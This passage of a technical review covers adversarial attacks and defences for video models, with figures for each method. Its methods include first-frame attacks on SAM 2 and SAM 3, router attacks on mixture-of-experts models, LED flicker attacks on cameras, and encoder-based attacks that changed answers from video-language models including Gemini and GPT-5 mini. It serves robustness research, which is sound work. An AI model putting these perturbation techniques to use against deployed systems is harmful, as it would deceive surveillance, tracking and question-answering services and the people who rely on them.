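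A is the table of attention weights from each frame to every other frame, averaged over the heads, and A′ is the same table for the attacked video. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries.

The table gives the average precision over all predicted labels for the whole test set, then the same measure under attack for the dataset's largest and smallest topic areas.

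| Training | Clean | Attacked | Attacked, Arts & Entertainment | Attacked, Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.0% | 72.9% | 74.9% | 54.5% |
| Adversarial | 92.4% | 82.0% | 84.4% | 65.1% |
| Adversarial with attention penalty (A-ART) | 92.0% | 91.0% | 88.5% | 71.5% |

On the whole test set, A-ART lost only one point under attack, compared with 19 for the ordinary model and 10 for ordinary adversarial training. As intended, the penalty also reduced the mean squared difference between the map's clean and attacked weights, from 4 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁸. A-ART lost more in the two topic areas, 5.6 points in Arts & Entertainment and 8.4 in Finance.

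### How far to trust the result

The attack changed precomputed features, not pixels. Changing pixel values by a few grey levels might move the features much further than ε = 0.5 allows, and some feature changes within that limit might not correspond to any real video. The attack also used the whole video's gradient and was not limited to one or a few frames, so the result is not direct evidence about temporally sparse perturbations.

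The main test used the same one-step attack as the model's training. A model can learn to resist a single gradient step but remain vulnerable to an attack that takes several. Lovisotto and colleagues mention earlier work that found this problem, called catastrophic overfitting, in vision transformers. Choudhary and colleagues ran one other check using DeepFool, an iterative method that looks for the smallest change that alters a prediction. A-ART required larger changes than the other two models. This is evidence against overfitting to the one-step attack, but DeepFool was not designed to account for the penalty.

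An adaptive attacker could leave the attention map alone and change only the values, which the penalty does not restrict. The attacker could also exploit the averaging over heads. If one head gives a frame more weight and another gives it less, the changes cancel in A even though both heads' outputs change.

The penalty may also work by making attention less selective. A model can keep its attention map from changing most simply by giving every frame nearly the same weight in every video. In the one example that Choudhary and colleagues plot, the highest attention on any frame was about ten times lower with A-ART than with ordinary adversarial training. They call this map smoother and consider that an advantage. Under Yudin and colleagues' bound, evenly spread attention should help because it lowers both ‖P‖ and m. But a model with such a map is close to one that averages its frames.

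Flattening attention did not reduce precision on clean videos here, perhaps because the labels are topics such as food or vehicles, which many frames of a video show. It might reduce precision on Something-Something v2, where a model has to relate frames to one another. The experiments do not include a model that averages the same features and has the same adversarial training. If such a model did as well as A-ART, keeping attention and adding the penalty would have no advantage over averaging.

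Sahu and Goyal (2021), in *Enhancing Transformer for Video Understanding Using Gated Multi-Level Attention*, applied the same idea to a larger design, the Gated Adversarial Transformer. It computes attention both over the whole video and within windows of 20 frames, then combines the results with a learned gate. Attention within a window can spread a change in one frame to at most 19 others, but attention over the whole video still spreads it to every frame.

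Sahu and Goyal had noticed that attention can concentrate on too few frames even without an attack. Given a news report about protests, an ordinary transformer put most of its weight on frames near the end that showed a crowd, and it tagged the video as sports. A model that used attention within windows spread the weight more evenly and tagged the video correctly.

They tried two penalties on the attention map. One was the penalty from A-ART. The other treats each row of the map as a probability distribution and uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which for a clean row P and an attacked row Q is

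½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), with M = (P + Q)/2.

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The result is zero when the clean and attacked rows are identical, and swapping the two rows does not change it.

The choice of penalty made almost no difference on clean videos, where average precision was 92.56% with the Jensen-Shannon penalty and 92.60% with the other. Sahu and Goyal report robustness only for the A-ART penalty, and their chart shows a clear improvement over ordinary adversarial training. That penalty reduced the average difference between clean and attacked maps from 1.23 to 0.02, and peak attention again fell about tenfold in their example. These results do not independently support A-ART, because Sahu and Goyal also worked on that paper and used the same dataset and one-step attack.

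### Tests on recent models

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare temporal with spatial attention when an attacker may alter only a few frames. *From Pretrain to Pain* is partly relevant because its attack includes a loss meant to disrupt the consistency between successive frames, but the attack perturbs the whole clip. In the benchmark by Plinskiy and colleagues, adding attention layers to TSM raised the average success rate of attacks from 54.9% to 64.2%, but these attacks were not limited to a few frames either.

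The versions of TimeSformer that Bertasius and colleagues trained with spatial, joint and divided attention would make a good comparison. All three take 8 frames, and their accuracy on Kinetics-400 differs by only about one point. An experimenter could perturb one frame at a time at the same ε, then repeat the test with the attention weights held at their values for the clean video. Any drop in success rate would show how much the attack depends on changing the weights. If the calculation for the classification token is right, the drop should be larger for joint attention than for divided attention.

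## Models that use a maximum, a memory or expert routing

Some models combine frames by keeping only the highest score or by storing past frames in a memory, and others route each clip to different parts of the network depending on its content. Researchers have recently attacked all three kinds, but in these studies only the routing models recognize actions. The models that keep the highest score detect anomalies, and those with a memory track and outline objects.

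### A maximum over anomaly scores

A video anomaly detector looks for unusual events, such as fights or road accidents in surveillance footage, and reports which frames show them. Labelling every frame by hand is expensive, so training videos usually have a single label that gives only whether an anomaly occurs somewhere in the video. Nafez, Vasei and colleagues (2025), in *FrameShield*, start from a detector that cuts a video into m chunks of 16 frames and gives each chunk an anomaly score S between 0 and 1. It trains on the highest score:

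loss = BCE(max(S₁, S₂, …, Sₘ), y)

Here y is 1 for an abnormal video and 0 for a normal one, and BCE is binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for a yes-or-no label.

Taking the maximum of the chunk scores allows one short event to mark a long video as abnormal. Only the highest-scoring chunk has a nonzero gradient, because small changes to the other scores do not affect the maximum. I-FGSM and PGD therefore do not perturb the other chunks.

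This weakens adversarial training. In a normal video, the attack raises the top score, so the same chunk keeps the top score and the attack never perturbs the others. In an abnormal video, the attack lowers the top score until another chunk scores higher, then perturbs that chunk, so it may reach a few chunks. Training therefore includes few perturbed versions of the remaining chunks. At test time, however, the detector outputs a score for every frame, and an attacker can target them all. The test attack in *FrameShield* raises the scores of normal frames and lowers those of abnormal frames at the same time.

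Nafez and colleagues measure detection by AUROC, the probability that a random abnormal frame scores higher than a random normal one. Guessing gives 50%, and 0% means that every abnormal frame scores lower than every normal one. They attacked a detector without adversarial training at ε = 2/255 and measured AUROC within abnormal videos only. On the MSAD dataset, an attack on the video's score, which the detector computes with a maximum, left AUROC at 48.6%, while an attack on the frame scores left it at 0.6%. Replacing the maximum with a smoother function or an attention-weighted average strengthened the attack on the video's score only slightly at best on MSAD.

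The zero gradients may not explain this whole gap, because the two attacks have different aims. An attack on the video's score only has to lower the high scores to hide an anomaly. That tends to level the scores, which would leave AUROC near 50%. Reversing the order of the frames' scores also requires raising the scores of normal frames.

FrameShield gives every chunk its own label. The detector first trains normally with the maximum, then labels each chunk of the abnormal training videos as abnormal if its score exceeds 0.5. These pseudo-labels can be wrong, but every chunk of a normal video is certain to be normal. Adversarial training then uses the sum of the chunks' separate losses:

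loss = BCE(S₁, y₁) + BCE(S₂, y₂) + … + BCE(Sₘ, yₘ)

Each chunk now has its own term and therefore its own gradient, so the training attack perturbs all of them.

To offset errors in the pseudo-labels, Nafez and colleagues add synthetic anomalies with exact labels. They make these by heavily distorting an object's region in a normal video and moving the distorted region along a curved path. On UCF-Crime, AUROC under attack, measured within abnormal videos, was 15.4% with pseudo-labels alone, 39.4% with synthetic anomalies alone, and 53.4% with both.

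The table shows AUROC over all test videos, before and after an attack with 1,000 steps at ε = 0.5/255.

| Training | ShanghaiTech | TAD | MSAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with a maximum | 96.4% → 2.0% | 90.3% → 3.4% | 81.2% → 0.2% |
| Adversarial, through the maximum | 87.3% → 37.1% | 86.2% → 26.1% | 79.1% → 26.6% |
| FrameShield | 89.5% → 87.1% | 85.1% → 77.2% | 78.9% → 76.2% |

Training on attacks through the maximum helped, but Nafez and colleagues describe the gain as insignificant, and the detector still performed worse than guessing.

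FrameShield is worse at finding the abnormal frames within a video than its overall scores suggest. Within abnormal videos, its AUROC under attack was 61.9% on ShanghaiTech, 30.0% on TAD and 60.2% on MSAD. On TAD it was only 50.9% even without an attack. Much of the overall score must therefore come from telling normal videos apart from abnormal ones.

The budget is also very small, at half a grey level. This is less than the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit video can store, and a sixteenth of the ε = 8/255 common in action recognition. Doubling the training budget to 1/255 destabilised training, and AUROC on clean ShanghaiTech videos fell from 95.4% to 68.1%, even with true frame labels. The tests let the attacker alter every frame, so they do not measure resistance to perturbations limited to a few frames.

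### A memory that keeps the first frame

*SAM 2* (2024) describes a model, also called SAM 2, that outlines a chosen object throughout a video. In the usual test, a user marks the object in the first frame with a click, a box or a mask (the object's exact pixels), and the model predicts a mask for each later frame. It merges each predicted mask with that frame's features and stores the result in a memory bank. According to *A Distractor-Aware Memory for Visual Object Tracking with SAM2* (2024), the bank always keeps the first frame and the six most recent ones.

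When a new frame arrives, its features supply the queries for an attention step, and the stored memories supply the keys and values. Shen, Liu and Ding (2026), in *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation*, write a simplified version of this step as

Aₜ = softmax(FₜBᵀ)B + Fₜ

where Fₜ contains the features of frame t and B contains the memories. The model predicts the mask from Aₜ. If frame t is clean, Fₜ is clean too, but it does not identify the object to follow. That information comes from B.

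If an attacker corrupts the first frame, SAM 2's memory of that frame describes the object wrongly, and the model may predict a wrong mask for the second frame. That mask becomes part of the second frame's memory, so the error can spread to later frames. After six more frames, all seven memories can be wrong even though six of the frames are clean. In a recurrent model, an error in the hidden state can fade over later clean frames, but SAM 2 reads the corrupted first memory again at every frame.

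*Distractors are the Real Enemy* (Gebremedhin, Alansari and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on 100-frame sections of video. The attack suppresses the predicted mask on the target and steers the model towards regions it might confuse with the target. One version perturbs only the first frame, and the other computes one pattern per video and adds it to every frame. The table compares the two versions at equal ε. Tracking quality is the average overlap between the predicted and true boxes, from 0 to 1. The segmentation score combines the accuracy of the mask and its outline, from 0 to 100.

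| ε | Tracking, first frame altered | Tracking, every frame altered | Segmentation, first frame altered | Segmentation, every frame altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.836 | 0.836 | 87.2 | 87.2 |
| 4/255 | 0.076 | 0.562 | 19.6 | 62.0 |
| 8/255 | 0.069 | 0.420 | 18.7 | 51.0 |
| 16/255 | 0.046 | 0.390 | 17.8 | 49.9 |

Altering only the first frame at 4/255 harmed tracking far more than altering every frame at 16/255. It made the model report the target as absent in 65.7% of the frames where it was visible, and mark a region that did not overlap the target in another 9.3%. The attacker needs almost no knowledge of the rest of the video. The attack in the table also used clean later frames to compute the perturbation, but an attack that used only the first frame still cut tracking quality to 0.131.

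The every-frame attack had to use the same pattern throughout, which may have weakened it. If the pattern shifts the features of the stored frame and the new frame in the same way, the two may still match. Altering more frames does not in itself weaken an attack, because an attacker who could choose a separate perturbation for each frame could always leave the later ones clean.

Results from Shen and colleagues fit this explanation. They attacked SAM 3, the successor to SAM 2, with universal patterns at ε = 10/255. They trained each pattern on the first frames of videos, the later frames, or both, and then added it to different parts of the test videos. The table gives segmentation scores on the DAVIS dataset, where SAM 3 scored 92.2 without an attack.

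| Pattern trained on | Added to first frame | Added to later frames | Added to all frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| First frames | 47.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Later frames | 70.1 | 13.6 | 28.9 |
| Both | 23.3 | 9.6 | 8.4 |

The pattern trained on later frames became a weaker attack when it was also added to the first frame, with the score rising from 13.6 to 28.9. The same happened on the two other datasets tested. The pattern trained on both the first and later frames largely avoided this problem, and adding it to all frames did more damage than adding it only to the first. The first frame is therefore not always the most damaging place to attack, but perturbing it alone still removed about three quarters of SAM 3's score.

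By contrast, in an earlier study of SAM 2, *Vanish into Thin Air*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that perturbing one randomly chosen middle frame caused little loss of accuracy. A likely reason is that the memory bank kept a clean memory of the first frame and dropped the altered frame's memory after a few more frames. They also found first-frame attacks to be of limited use, but in that test they computed a pattern on the first frame and added it to the later frames too. The result therefore does not contradict the success of perturbing the first frame alone.

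Gebremedhin and colleagues tried two defences and recomputed the attack against each. The first used adversarial training on part of the image encoder, and the second reduced the influence of memories in which the model had low confidence. Together they raised tracking quality under the one-frame attack only from 0.076 to 0.133.

The first frame has this much influence because the user marks the object there and the model never discards its memory of that frame. An ordinary action classifier has no such frame, so these numbers cannot predict how it would respond to one altered frame. They are more relevant to classifiers that store some frames permanently.

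### A router that chooses an expert

A mixture-of-experts model contains several networks, called experts, and a small network called the router that decides how much weight each expert gets. For a clip x, the output is

F(x) = w₁(x)E₁(x) + w₂(x)E₂(x) + … + w_M(x)E_M(x)

where Eᵢ(x) contains expert i's scores for the labels and wᵢ(x) is its weight. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts*, used four experts and a router that selects just one per clip. This saves computation because the other three do not have to run. The experts in their main experiments were 3D convolutional networks.

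The router chooses one expert for the whole clip. A small change in its scores does not affect the label as long as the same expert has the highest score, but if another expert's score becomes higher, a different network classifies the clip.

The router attack maximises

CE(R(x + δ), r) + λ‖R(x + δ) − R(x)‖² / ‖δ‖² − γ CE(R(x + δ), r′)

Here R is the router's output, δ is the perturbation, CE is cross-entropy, r is the expert chosen for the clean clip, and r′ is the expert with the lowest score. The first term pushes the router away from r. The second rewards a large change in the router's output relative to the size of the perturbation, and the third pulls the router towards r′, which Wang and colleagues expect to be a weak expert for that clip. The joint attack adds this objective to one that makes the whole model misclassify the clip.

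Their defence, J-TLAT, has three steps in every pass through the training data. It first trains the router to keep its choice of expert under attack, then trains the two experts that an attacked router ranks highest, and finally trains the whole model. The table compares J-TLAT with ordinary adversarial training of the same model design on UCF101. The figures are the share of all test videos classified correctly, with attacks at ε = 8/255.

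| Attack | Ordinary adversarial training | J-TLAT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 54.3% |
| PGD on the whole model | 19.2% | 36.4% |
| Router only | 18.2% | 51.9% |
| Router and experts jointly | 6.2% | 34.0% |

With ordinary adversarial training, attacking only the router did about as much damage as a standard attack on the whole model. It's unclear how much of this came from the router choosing the wrong expert, because that expert also receives the perturbed clip, which may itself cause errors. Giving the clean clip to the expert that the attacked router chose would separate the two effects.

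J-TLAT almost eliminated the damage from the router attack. A router that sent every clip to the same expert would also be immune to this attack, so the result is more impressive if the router still divides clips among several experts. The joint attack is a harder test. With J-TLAT, the model still classified 34.0% of videos correctly under that attack, though its training had used attacks of the same family. Accuracy was similar, at 34.3%, under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks not used in training.

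None of these tests confines the change to a few frames. The attack does treat frames differently, with a step size for frame t of

αₜ = αε / (1 + log(1 + √Vₜ))

where α is a base rate and Vₜ accumulates the size of the frame's gradient over the steps so far. Frames with large gradients take smaller steps. This spreads the attack over the clip, whereas the frame-selection methods described earlier concentrate on the frames with the largest gradients. One altered frame might still be enough to switch experts if the router's top two scores are close, but that remains untested.

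### One score under a mean and under a maximum

Suppose a detector divides a video into 16 chunks, scores each from 0 to 1, and flags the video if the combined score exceeds 0.5. The table shows what happens when an attacker changes one chunk's score.

| Scores before the attack | Change to one chunk | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.1 | 0.1 → 0.9 | 0.10 → 0.15 | 0.1 → 0.9 |
| One 0.9, the rest 0.1 | 0.9 → 0.1 | 0.15 → 0.10 | 0.9 → 0.1 |
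| Two 0.9, the rest 0.1 | 0.9 → 0.1 | 0.20 → 0.15 | 0.9 → 0.9 |

An attacker can cause a false alarm by raising the score of one chunk if the model takes the maximum, but would have to raise nine chunks to 0.9 if it takes the mean. To hide an event from a model that uses the maximum, the attacker has to lower every chunk that scores above 0.5, which is easy if the event is short and harder if it fills several chunks. The mean is harder to change, but it would miss these short events even without an attack.

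The same arithmetic applies to action labels. Suppose a model scores 25 snippets and gives the true label 8 and a wrong label 3 in each. If the model takes each label's maximum score, the attacker only has to raise the wrong label's score by more than 5 in one snippet. Lowering the true label's score there would not help, because it is still 8 in the other 24. If the model averages the scores instead, lowering the true label's score helps as much as raising the wrong label's, but the two changes in that snippet must add up to more than 125.

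## Perturbations made without knowing the clip or the model

Most of the attacks described so far require the exact clip the model will classify, and many also require the model's gradients. Outside a laboratory, an attacker may have neither. This could weaken an attack on a few frames more than an attack on every frame, because the few altered frames may fall outside the clip or have little effect on the model's prediction. Researchers have mostly responded by altering every frame, so their success rates do not apply to attacks on a few frames.

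### A perturbation that can start anywhere

In *Stealthy Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*, Li, Neupane and colleagues (2019) attack C3D as it labels a live stream. The system slides a 16-frame window along the stream and feeds each window to C3D. The attacker knows the model's weights and can alter frames before they reach it, but does not know where a window will start and has no time to compute a new perturbation for each one. Li and colleagues therefore compute a universal perturbation of 16 frames, p₁ to p₁₆, and repeat it along the stream.

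If a window starts five frames late, it receives p₆ to p₁₆ followed by p₁ to p₅. The window still contains the whole pattern, but in rotated order, which may not work. To see why, Li and colleagues used an existing attack to compute perturbations for the same frame at different positions in the window. When the frame was fifth in one window and ninth in another, the two perturbations had a correlation of only 0.39, where 1 would mean they were identical apart from their size.

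Their solution is to train the pattern on all 16 rotations. A generator network produces the pattern p, and training minimises

Σₒ [λ Σₓ −log(1 − Q(x + pₒ)) + Σₓ′ −log Q(x′ + pₒ)]

Here pₒ is the pattern rotated by o frames, Q is the probability of the true label, x runs over clips of one target action, and x′ runs over clips of all other actions. The first part hides the target action, such as a fall in a care home. The second part keeps the labels of other actions correct, so that a burst of strange labels does not reveal the attack. Without the second part, C3D classified only 45.2% of the other UCF101 clips correctly.

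The table gives the share of target clips that C3D mislabelled, averaged over all 16 possible starts. Jester is a dataset of hand gestures.

| Dataset and target action | Pattern trained for one start | Pattern trained for every start |
|---|---|---|
| UCF101, applying lipstick | 68.3% | 84.0% |
| Jester, sliding hand right | 52.4% | 85.1% |
| Jester, shaking hand | 57.8% | 79.0% |

The pattern trained for one start worked on 84.5% of the lipstick clips when the start was known, but it must have averaged about 67% at the other 15 starts. This drop was larger on Jester, where the label depends more on movement. With the pattern trained for every start, C3D still labelled 87.5% of the other actions correctly on UCF101, compared with 91.8% without an attack.

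Li and colleagues also tried adding the same image to all 16 frames, so that it does not matter at which frame the clip starts. On UCF101, this worked about as well as the rotating pattern, apparently because C3D recognises many of the actions from their appearance. On Jester, where the target gesture was a shaking hand, the image caused 70.9% of the target clips to be misclassified, but only 54.8% of the clips of other gestures were still labelled correctly.

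The patterns change each pixel by at most 10 grey levels. Li and colleagues call this nearly imperceptible but did not test whether viewers notice it. The live-video attack by Hwang and colleagues alters fewer frames, but its limit on the change to each pixel is at least three times as high.

### Shifting the colour of whole frames

In *Over the Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks Against Video Recognition Networks*, Pony, Naeh and Mannor add the same colour offset to every pixel in a frame and change the offset from frame to frame. The perturbation varies over time but not across the frame, the reverse of a temporally sparse attack. Their version of I3D takes 90 frames, so the attacker chooses 270 numbers, three for each frame. An attacker who perturbs a single frame of 224 by 224 pixels chooses 150,528 numbers.

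Flickering usually needs a larger change per pixel, and the gradient shows why. For a small shift of at most ε, the loss L can rise by about

ε · Σ |Σₚ ∂L/∂xₚ|

where the inner sum runs over the pixels p of one colour channel in one frame, and the outer sum over channels and frames. If the attacker could change each pixel separately, the absolute value would go inside the inner sum. Pixels whose gradients have opposite signs cancel under flickering, but both contribute to an ordinary perturbation.

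Pony and colleagues penalise both the size of the offsets and their roughness, meaning abrupt changes from frame to frame. In one video of a juggler, the average offset was 3.0% of the pixel range when they minimised size and 7.5% when they minimised roughness. They found the second version less noticeable, even though its offsets were larger, because the colour drifted more smoothly.

The table shows the results on I3D with Kinetics-400, with the offsets converted to grey levels.

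| Flickering pattern | Success | Average offset |
|---|---|---|
| Computed for each video | 100% | 2.6 |
| Computed for each class | 90.2% | 33 |
| One for all videos | 93.0% | 40 |
| One for all videos, any starting point | 83.1% | 46 |

For the last row, Pony and colleagues shifted the pattern by a random number of frames at every training step, much as Li and colleagues did. Not knowing the start lowered the attack's result by about 10 points.

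Any strong flicker disturbs a video model to some extent. With offsets limited to 20% of the pixel range (51 grey levels), the universal pattern fooled I3D on 93.0% of videos, while offsets drawn at random from the pattern's highest and lowest values fooled it on 48.0%. At half that limit, the rates were 58.4% and 23.6%.

The same controls help in judging whether attacks transfer between models. Pony and colleagues computed patterns on each of three similar 18-layer convolutional networks and tested them on the other two. At the 20% limit, 56% to 75% of the attacks succeeded, only 12 to 17 percentage points more than with the best random flicker. Much of the apparent transfer is therefore due to the networks' general sensitivity to flicker.

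The attacker does not need access to the video file. Pony and colleagues played their patterns through a coloured LED bulb in a room where a camera was filming, and in one example I3D labelled ironing as drawing. The correct label took time to return after the attack stopped, because the model's 90-frame input still held altered frames. They give examples but no success rate for the bulb. They say that people can see the universal pattern, so this attack suits systems that nobody is watching, or places where a flickering lamp would not arouse suspicion.

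### Adding frames at the end

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Appending Adversarial Frames for Universal Video Attack*, add a few black frames with the words "thanks for watching" to the end of a clip and perturb only these, leaving the original frames unchanged. Viewers see the extra frames but are used to such endings.

In the basic white-box attack, two of the 28 frames given to the model are perturbed end cards. The attack fooled six models on 95% to 100% of UCF101 videos, and it needed a smaller average change per altered frame than an attack on the original frames did.

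The table compares the two methods in two harder tests on UCF101, one with universal perturbations and one with unseen models. In the unseen-model test, the attacker uses the other five models to compute a perturbation for each video.

| Model | Universal, original frames | Universal, added frames | Unseen model, original frames | Unseen model, added frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D (ResNet) | 95.4% | 98.1% | 0% | 39.5% |
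| I3D (Inception) | 2.6% | 69.3% | 0% | 2.0% |
| CNN with LSTM | 18.1% | 47.1% | 35.7% | 77.6% |
| C3D | 97.9% | 98.1% | 0% | 20.8% |
| ResNet3D | 45.2% | 96.6% | 0% | 6.4% |
| P3D | 20.7% | 98.4% | 15.4% | 59.0% |

Added frames did better in every row, though in the universal test their perturbations were also larger on five of the six models. They also have an advantage in that test because the picture under the perturbation is the same in every video. Transfer to unseen models averaged only about 34%, and the attack almost always failed on two of the six models, although Chen and colleagues describe the transfer as strong.

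A further test on ResNet3D confined the perturbation to a square within the added frames. The success rate fell slowly as the square shrank to half the frame, and sharply when it shrank to a fifth.

### When the sampling rule skips the altered frames

Chen and colleagues' added frames always reach the model because they are part of its 28-frame input. With a longer video, the model could miss them. Suppose an attacker adds four frames to the end of a 300-frame video, and the model divides the video into eight equal segments and takes the middle frame of each. The last segment is 38 frames long, so its middle frame comes well before the four added ones, and the model never receives them. The attacker would have to add about 20 frames, or two thirds of a second, before one of them entered the clip. That is still short for an end card, but the attacker has to know the sampling rule to be sure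 that 20 frames are enough.

Sparse sampling can also help an attacker. Li and colleagues describe an earlier attack on Google's video-labelling service, which sampled only the first frame of each second. The attackers inserted one image per second and so controlled everything the service took in. But they had to know which frame the service started from, because images inserted one frame late would have had no effect.

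The same problem arises with TimeSformer, which samples 8 frames spaced 32 apart. If an attacker alters one frame within the clip's span without knowing which frames will be sampled, it has a 1 in 32 chance of being sampled. Altering 32 consecutive frames would ensure that exactly one sampled frame is altered, but the change would stay on screen for about a second, far longer than in the viewing test by Hwang and colleagues.

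Video-language models, which give written answers to questions about a video, present the same difficulty when they sample a few frames from a long recording. If a model samples 8 of 300 frames and the attacker alters 30 at random, the model has a 43% chance of sampling none of the altered frames.

Like a TSN, a model that averages the features of T frames before classifying the clip reduces a change in one frame's features to 1/T of its size. Altering every frame avoids this reduction only if the features of all frames shift in the same direction. If the directions are unrelated, the average change is about 1/√T of the change in each frame, or a quarter with 16 frames. Models that keep each frame's features separate do not reduce a change in this way.

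### Different models rely on different frames

Transfer attacks take their gradients from a model other than the target, called the surrogate. In *Boosting the Transferability of Video Adversarial Examples via Temporal Translation*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021) proposed that these attacks often fail because different video models rely on different moments of the clip.

They tested this on six convolutional networks: SlowFast, a non-local network (an I3D with a few attention-like layers) and a temporal pyramid network (TPN), each with 50 and with 101 layers. For 400 Kinetics-400 clips, they scored how much each frame mattered to each model. One score was the rise in the loss when they blanked the frame, another was the rise when they replaced it with the average of its neighbours, and a third came from the gradients of the last convolutional layers. They then compared two models' rankings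 with Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (T(T² − 1))

where d is the difference between a frame's two ranks and T is the number of frames. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. Wei and colleagues report low correlations between different models.

This would be a serious problem for an attacker who picks a few frames on a surrogate. If two models' rankings of 32 frames were unrelated, their four most important frames would have an average of only 0.5 frames in common, and 57% of the time they would have none. Wei and colleagues did not test a sparse attack, so this is an inference from their premise. It agrees with the separate cycles of vulnerable frames in I3D and SlowFast, and with Mu and colleagues' finding that the best positions depend on the classifier.

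The rankings may make the disagreement look larger than it is. Neighbouring frames are so similar that replacing one with the average of its neighbours changes little, so small random differences could reorder the frames. Also, a frame that matters when missing may not be the one where a small perturbation does the most damage.

Their attack, temporal translation, perturbs every frame and tries not to depend on the surrogate's preferred positions. It shifts the clip by up to seven frames in each direction, computes a gradient for each of the 15 versions, moves the gradients back into line, and combines them:

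g = Σᵢ ωᵢ S₋ᵢ(∇J(Sᵢ(x + δ), y)), for i from −7 to 7

Sᵢ shifts the clip by i frames, and frames that leave one end re-enter at the other. The weights ωᵢ are largest for small shifts. At ε = 16, the attack fooled unseen models on an average of 61.6% of Kinetics-400 clips and 48.6% of UCF101 clips. Adding it to an existing ten-step attack with momentum raised average success on Kinetics-400 from 40.6% to 63.5%.

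Wei and colleagues' explanation for the gain is less certain. Moving frames to random positions should break the link with the surrogate's preferred positions more thoroughly than small shifts do, yet in the ten-step attack random positions succeeded 23.3% of the time and small shifts 43.4%. Wei and colleagues attribute this difference to steadier gradients, so small shifts may help partly by smoothing the gradient, as several methods for attacking image models also do.

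### From convolutional networks to transformers

*Temporal Consistency Constrained Transferable Adversarial Attacks with Background Mixup for Action Recognition* (2025) presents BMTC, an attack that uses the link between actions and their settings, such as surfing and the sea. BMTC removes people and objects from videos of other classes and mixes the remaining backgrounds faintly into the clip. A selection network, trained by reinforcement learning, picks the background for each frame. BMTC then runs PGD on the surrogate model to move its prediction towards the background's class. An added loss makes the gradients of neighbouring frames point in similar directions.

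On Kinetics-400, BMTC fooled unseen convolutional networks on an average of 75.7% of clips, compared with 62.8% for temporal translation and 15.5% for plain PGD. BMTC perturbations computed on the three convolutional surrogates also transferred to transformers, fooling TimeSformer on 61% to 67% of clips, Motionformer on 58% to 60%, Video Swin on 67% to 70%, and the Video Transformer Network on 67% to 73%. Temporal translation fooled these four models on 32% to 51% of clips.

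The transformers take 16 frames spaced four apart, while the convolutional networks take 32 frames spaced two apart on this dataset. If the two clips cover the same stretch of video, half of the altered frames never reach the transformer. A whole-clip attack can tolerate this loss because every frame the transformer receives is still altered, but an attack on four chosen frames might lose all four.

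BMTC's attacker needs some access to the models it attacks or to models like them, because the selection network's reward includes the outputs of three target models. Those three were probably the convolutional networks, in which case the results on transformers are the better test of transfer to an unknown model.

Transfer also depends heavily on the budget. The table summarises BMTC's results on UCF101 for 12 pairs of surrogate and target with different designs.

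| ε | Lowest success | Average | Highest success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 5% | 14% |
| 8 | 16% | 31% | 40% |
| 16 | 52% | 66% | 78% |
| 32 | 84% | 94% | 100% |

Altering every frame at ε = 8 without the attacked model's gradients succeeded on about 31% of clips. Hwang and colleagues used the gradients and succeeded on 91% to 99% of clips by altering only one frame at the same ε. The datasets and models differ, but the size of the gap suggests that access to the model can matter more than the number of frames altered.

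### Attacking through a public encoder

An attacker may not know the whole system but may guess which public model it contains. Many systems use a pretrained encoder to turn video frames into features, then add their own layers on top. In *From Pretrain to Pain*, Lu, Yu and colleagues present the Transferable Video Attack, which targets such systems using only the encoder, without knowledge of their task or labels.

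The attack maximises three quantities at once. The first is the distance between the clean and altered features. The second is a contrastive loss, which is high when a frame's altered features no longer match its own clean features better than those of other frames. The third aims to break the similarity between adjacent frames:

1/(T − 1) · Σₜ (1 − cos(zₜ, zₜ₊₁))

Here zₜ contains the altered features of frame t, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way.

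Lu and colleagues computed perturbations on VideoMAE at ε = 8/255 and tested them on temporal action detection, the task of finding when each action in a long video starts and ends. On the THUMOS14 dataset, three detectors that use a frozen encoder fell from a mean average precision of about 50 to below 0.5. AdaTAD, which fine-tunes VideoMAE, fell from 53.2 to 4.1. An existing attack on the same encoder reduced the four detectors' average to 9.9, so access to the encoder accounts for most of the drop.

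The attack also works on video-language models. Lu and colleagues used the models' public encoders to compute perturbations that changed 71.9% of Video-LLaVA's correct answers to action recognition questions, 57.1% of VideoChat2's and 76.1% of LLaVA-NeXT's. On another benchmark, the attack changed 79.0% of Video-LLaVA's correct answers about fine-grained actions but only 20.0% of those about changes of state. At twice the budget, perturbations computed on one public encoder, SigLIP, changed 48.8% of correct answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash and 33.3% from GPT-5 mini, two commercial models that newer ones have since replaced.

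These attacks alter every frame, and the adjacent-frame loss contributes little to them. On THUMOS14, average precision was 9.9 with only the feature distance, 9.1 with the adjacent-frame loss added, 1.4 with the contrastive loss added instead, and 1.2 with all three.

BMTC gains more from a nearly opposite approach, a loss that aligns the gradients of neighbouring frames. Removing this loss lowered its success rate on UCF101 by 8 to 12 points. Both losses could help, since one aligns the direction of the attack and the other separates the resulting features. Alignment may have helped more because a victim model that averages over time dilutes aligned changes less. No published test of either attack tries each loss in turn on the same victim models, which would settle the question.

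## Attention and convolution compared in benchmarks

BMTC fooled convolutional networks somewhat more often than transformers, but the two groups processed clips of different lengths, so its success rates do not show which kind of model is more robust. Benchmarks allow a closer comparison because they apply the same perturbations to many models. They suggest that attention models usually withstand accidental damage such as noise better than convolutional models, but have no clear advantage against deliberate attacks.

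### Noise, blur and frozen frames

*A Large-scale Robustness Analysis of Video Action Recognition Models* (Schiappa, Biyani and colleagues, 2023) tests six models on videos with the kinds of damage that cameras and networks cause. Four are convolutional (R3D, I3D, SlowFast and X3D) and two are transformers (TimeSformer and MViT). The study uses 18 kinds of damage at five strengths each, or 90 perturbations. Most kinds are noise, blur, compression or camera motion, but five affect the order or timing of frames. Freezing, for example, holds random frames still, as when a video buffers. Reversal plays the video backwards, and jumbling shuffles the frames within segments of 4 to 64 frames.

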